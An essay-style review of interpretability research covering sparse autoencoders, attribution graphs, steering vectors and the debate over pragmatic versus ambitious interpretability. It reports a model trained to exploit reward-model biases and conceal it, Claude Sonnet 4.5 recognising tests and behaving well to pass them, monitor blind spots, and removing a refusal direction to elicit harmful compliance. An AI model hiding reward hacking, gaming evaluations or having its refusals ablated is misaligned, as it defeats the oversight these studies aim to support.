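Migliorini and colleagues also used 291 of the 16,384 latents to predict binding strength, as estimated by Boltz-2 rather than measured in a laboratory, and accounted for about half of the variation. In each layer, most of the ten latents with the greatest influence responded to the small molecule instead of the protein. The database has few labels for such molecules, so the researchers could not work out what these latents represent. Comparing latents with existing labels works well for finding concepts biologists already have, but it can't identify new ones.

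Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer and scGPT, which, like "virtual cells", learn from gene activity, each using data from about 30 million cells. The atlas lists 82,525 latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. These totals are weak evidence of how many concepts the models contain, because Kendiukhov chose the size of the dictionaries. Geneformer has 18 layers with 4,608 latents each, or 82,944 in all, and nearly all were active at some point.

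About half of Geneformer's latents and a third of scGPT's matched known groups of genes, such as those for cell division. When Kendiukhov removed 50 of Geneformer's latents one at a time, the model's predictions for the matching genes typically changed more than twice as much as its predictions for other genes. Geneformer therefore uses at least some of this information about gene groups.

To test for knowledge of gene regulation, Kendiukhov used data on leukaemia cells with one gene turned down, as Ota and colleagues had. At least one latent responded for 92 of 100 genes. But the responding latents matched the known target genes of only three of 48 transcription factors. Training the SAEs on cells from several tissues raised this to five, though three factors that had previously passed no longer did.

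This is probably because Geneformer learned from undisturbed cells. If a transcription factor activates genes B and C, then B and C rise and fall together, but turning down B need not affect C. A model can use such correlations to predict undisturbed cells well without representing which genes regulate which. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the list of known targets is incomplete and Kendiukhov ran this test only on Geneformer. Geneformer could also represent regulation across combinations of latents. Still, in this case finding meaningful latents did not amount to finding a mechanism.

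### Trusting a prediction without a mechanism

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a language model may only need to know when it will fail. AlphaFold 2 is the best argument that this is possible without a mechanism. It gives each position a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with the real accuracy for 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. On average,

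accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

so a score of 90 corresponded to an accuracy of about 89. Users can therefore tell which predictions to trust, although nobody can fully explain how the network makes them. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on folds unlike any in its training data, whereas decades of work on the underlying physics had not produced a method of comparable accuracy. Developers could similarly train a monitor to predict a language model's errors or dishonest answers, and test it in blind contests like CASP. This fits the pragmatic aims that some interpretability researchers have adopted.

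The argument against relying on such a monitor is that good average results can hide failures on unusual inputs. If a new kind of deception is rare, a monitor that misses every case can still have almost perfect accuracy, just as failing to learn one rare fact barely changes a language model's average loss. AlphaFold's confidence score is reliable across natural proteins, but it stayed almost the same when a few changes to the immune receptor produced a very different structure. If developers train a language model to satisfy a monitor, training may also favour behaviour that the monitor misses. Protein prediction doesn't have this problem, because predicting a protein's structure doesn't change the protein.

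A mechanistic explanation can also fail on new inputs, as when prompts that repeat both names exposed a gap in the published account of GPT-2 Small's name circuit. Both monitors and mechanistic explanations therefore need testing on inputs unlike those used to develop them, with answers that researchers can establish independently. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill could do this for proteins because they knew from chemistry how a ruined binding pocket should behave. In a small test of this kind, Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict errors on long lists. A monitor trained only on short lists would have had no examples of those errors to learn from.

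## Observation of large language models: how far each approach has got

Researchers have tried both component-level and higher-level methods on large language models, and the results are more direct evidence than any precedent from another field. The most detailed component-level work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, arrives at particular words. The main higher-level alternative is representation engineering, which finds a direction in the model's activations for a concept such as honesty and shifts the activations along it to change the model's behaviour. Learning mechanics is also a higher-level theory, but it doesn't identify the concepts in a particular model.

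### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to choose one word or word fragment on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one. The first step is to replace the model's neurons, many of which are polysemantic, with a second model called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder takes the activations entering a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds its own input. The transcoder's units are latents like those of an SAE, though Anthropic calls them features.

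"Cross-layer" means that a latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If a(1) to a(ℓ) list the activity of the latents in the first ℓ layers, the predicted output of layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where each W is a table of weights. Training reduces the prediction error and penalises the use of many latents at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents.

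In a small research model with 18 layers, the version with a transcoder predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two adjustments for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they freeze the attention patterns, so that each attention head attends to the same positions as in the original model. The adjusted version then reproduces the original's output exactly, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the steps are right.

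With attention frozen, the influence of one latent on another is a simple product. The arrow from a source latent s to a target latent t has the strength

A = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the target's total input is the sum of its arrows. For instance, a source with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2. If the only other source contributes 0.5, the first supplies about 70 per cent of the target's input.

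Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then sort the remaining latents by hand into groups with related meanings, and test the proposed steps by changing activations in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

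Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas latents together activate latents that promote "Austin".

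A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues note that the two paths form a coherent feed-forward loop, the motif biologists found in *E. coli*.

They then tested the graph on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

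The swap is strong evidence for a Texas step on this prompt, because the hypothesis predicted one specific wrong answer. Some of the other agreement with the graph is weaker evidence, because the method holds early layers at their altered values, so effects within those layers have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence.

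A second case is closer to what safety researchers need. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to keep quiet about it. Lindsey and colleagues found a latent for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but for only one of the same 100 messages without the dialogue format. One of the biases favoured ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing this latent and several related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

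Another bias favoured putting chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the bias latents changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables", but in this case most of the influence ran through ordinary cooking latents, so a researcher who found only the bias latents would have missed the stronger mechanism.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had no fixed standard for "satisfying" and did not choose the prompts at random, so this is not a success rate in the usual sense. They say that even in the successful cases, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

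Frozen attention causes some of the failures. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" influences the prediction, but not how the model found it by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". Induction heads do this matching and are among the best-understood circuits in language models, so on this prompt the newer method explains less than the older ones did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to include explanations of attention patterns.

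Error nodes cause other problems because nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer that are active by default, and a familiar name switches them off. To explain why the model made up an answer about a half-familiar name, researchers have to work out why those latents were inactive.

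The latents can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. Grouping latents by hand avoids this problem, but different researchers might group them differently. Transcoder latents may also vary between training runs, as SAE latents do.

The most basic limit is that a transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly without computing it the way the layer does. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the adjusted version and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. Long chains of arrows are therefore less reliable than short ones.

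For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to certify that a model is safe. If they looked for a dangerous motive and found none, there would still be a significant chance that they had missed one.

### More graphs, less labour

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that handles images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected sentences in a model's written reasoning to detect reasoning that doesn't match the internal computation.

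Much of the 2026 work tries to have AI do the labour. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model groups the latents. The researchers report that the results are already useful, and they give a proof of concept for a broad search that finds interesting graphs without anyone choosing the topic first. But they tested the method on only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignores where each latent is in the network and how the latents influence one another.

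Checking an explanation has proved harder to automate than proposing one. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gave AI agents circuits that researchers had already located and asked them to explain what the parts do. Agents built on stronger models usually proposed hypotheses grounded in the evidence, but they often failed to test them properly because their plans for causal tests were incomplete or their code didn't run properly.

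Automation also doesn't reduce the number of graphs needed. Each graph explains the choice of one word or word fragment, so fully explaining an answer 10,000 fragments long would take 10,000 graphs, plus some explanation of how they fit together.

### Reading and steering directions

Representation engineering skips the tracing. In its simplest form, a researcher takes two prompts that differ in one concept, records the activations h for each, and subtracts:

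v = h(with the concept) − h(without it)

To read the concept in a new activation, the researcher multiplies the activation by v, entry by entry, and adds up the results. To steer the model, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of v from the activations. For example, if v = (1, 2) and a new activation is h = (3, 1), the reading is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Subtracting v from h gives (2, −1), which lowers the reading to 0.

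The best-documented success comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

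This result was useful for a decision about a real model, and the researchers didn't need to know which circuits detect a test. Exactly what they removed is less clear, because a vector from one pair of prompts captures every difference between them. Steering a model hard enough in almost any direction can also disrupt it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the main difficulty in such work is showing that a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. One way to check is to steer equally hard in unrelated directions and see whether misaligned behaviour also appears.

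Labels for directions can be wrong even when steering works. Earlier researchers found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and removing it makes models comply with harmful requests. The experiments by Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this direction may represent harm in general rather than refusal. Others have found several independent directions that affect refusal. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to switch refusals off, but it matters to someone who uses the direction as a monitor, because a direction that represents harm could miss refusals of harmless requests, such as when the model doesn't know the answer.

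Anthropic did a good deal of work at this level in 2026. According to summaries relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its researchers found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these influence what the model writes. They also trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language.

The two approaches may be able to help each other. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer behaviour. If that holds up, researchers could use these connections to choose which latents to change.

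### Programs and weather

The case for studying parts also draws on software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared a trained network to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but which no longer contains the names and comments its programmers wrote. A program with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, too many to test, but its code may be only a few lines long. Engineers recover the meaning of the code by working out what each variable in memory stands for. Olah regards features as the variables of a network, and finding them as arguably the central task.

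Olah also replied to people who think modularity matters most. He argued that a program written as one enormous function is hard to understand, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be far harder to understand. On this view, the modest modularity of trained networks is a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of finding their features.

In their AI Frontiers article against mechanistic interpretability, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the variables may not exist in a form people can understand. Besides the weather, they use human psychology as an example. A driver often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next, they say, because many small influences contributed. They also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that programmers would have solved pedestrian recognition long ago if simple rules were enough.

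Olah's earlier essay contains a reply to this. Olah expects explanations to be long and the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program. Operating systems are also enormous, and engineers do eventually understand them. That answers the argument from size, but engineers wrote operating systems, mostly in meaningful pieces, and no one wrote a network that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly present it as a hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and they call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis. The Dallas experiment supports it for one kind of question, but it remains open for the rest because the graphs gave no insight on some prompts.

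Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record and conclude that its returns have been close to zero. In one of their examples, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished in another set of texts. In another, a DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and the parts they had identified performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

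The objection about labour has weakened since then. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, they usually have the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it takes longer. The objection about changed formats still applies, because each graph covers only one prompt. But the verdict of near-zero returns is too harsh, because the article's list of failures leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier.

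Those graphs also revealed that Claude sometimes plans its rhymes, which a top-down search might have missed because a researcher has to choose a concept before building a steering vector. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had not thought to look for planning and expected Claude to write rhyming couplets by improvising until the last word. But latents for candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were already active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

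### Google DeepMind changes course

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the modular addition network and now heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made the most notable change of position. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes his reason: "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn’t really panned out."

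*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December the whole team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of fully reverse engineering networks. The researchers now choose a practical problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first.

They rely on their own experience as the precedent. They spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error, and later felt they had learned little from it. They learned more from trying to use SAEs for particular tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a few latents to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. They also cite self-repair, which makes ablation results harder to interpret, and the long chains of reasoning and tool use in newer models. They see no sign that weight-sparse transformers and similar designs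 will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, someone who appears to be Hendrycks called this outcome entirely foreseeable. Google DeepMind's researchers now agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that complete reverse engineering is far out of reach, but they don't rule it out. They still regard SAEs as powerful tools for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as implicit planning and hidden goals.

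Another commenter raised the opposite objection, citing physics and biology as precedents. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, the commenter argued, so researchers who insist on a practical use within ten years may never make discoveries of that kind. Google DeepMind allows for curiosity-driven work, but suggests limiting an exploratory project to a set period, such as two weeks, and then testing its insights on a concrete task. That approach would suit the study of a single behaviour better than the search for a theory like natural selection.

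*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post, argues that work on measurable tasks will displace efforts to understand models. Interpretability tools take a lot of resources, and if they have to compete with less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that scores well will survive. The post also criticises the attempt to have Claude describe its own activations, because the description may be invented and nobody can trace which part of the activation produced it.

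Google DeepMind replies that a task can measure understanding itself. In one exercise, a team gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to find it. This is a good answer for tasks of that kind, but it doesn't help in a case like Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a crude vector performed best and left the mechanism unexplained.

Researchers remained divided between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability during 2026. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list both among six research orientations. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

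### Several levels at once

Some researchers think there is no need to choose between studying parts and studying wholes. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) draw on neuroscience and on David Marr's three levels of description. In Marr's terms, a cash register's goal is to add numbers, its algorithm may use decimal or binary arithmetic, and its implementation may be gears or silicon. He and colleagues argue that each level contributes something the others can't, and that findings at one level narrow the possibilities at the next.

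Critics of component-level explanation cite the worm *C. elegans* as their main precedent. Biologists mapped all its neurons and the connections between them, but the map alone did not explain the worm's behavior. The critics also repeat Marr's remark that understanding how birds fly should start with aerodynamics, not feathers. This is a fair warning against collecting circuits without asking what they are for. But the worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, whereas researchers know every weight in an artificial neural network and can change any activation. The worm is therefore better evidence against relying on wiring alone than against component-level explanation in general.

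Williams and colleagues go further and reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. On this view, when an SAE splits one latent into several, the split is not necessarily an error.

Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This avoids excusing every decomposition, including the artefacts that SAEs are known to produce. For example, a latent for words starting with S that misses "short" would fail as a spelling detector at any level.

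He and colleagues use deception to illustrate the questions researchers ask at each level. At the top, researchers have to define what counts as lying for a language model and when lying would serve its goals. In the middle, they ask how the model represents what is true and what it intends to say, which a steering vector or a group of latents might reveal. At the bottom, they ask which heads and layers carry out the computation, and whether it is localized or spread throughout the model. He and colleagues observe that most interpretability research has focused on the bottom level and the least on the top, although building a deception monitor first requires a definition of lying.
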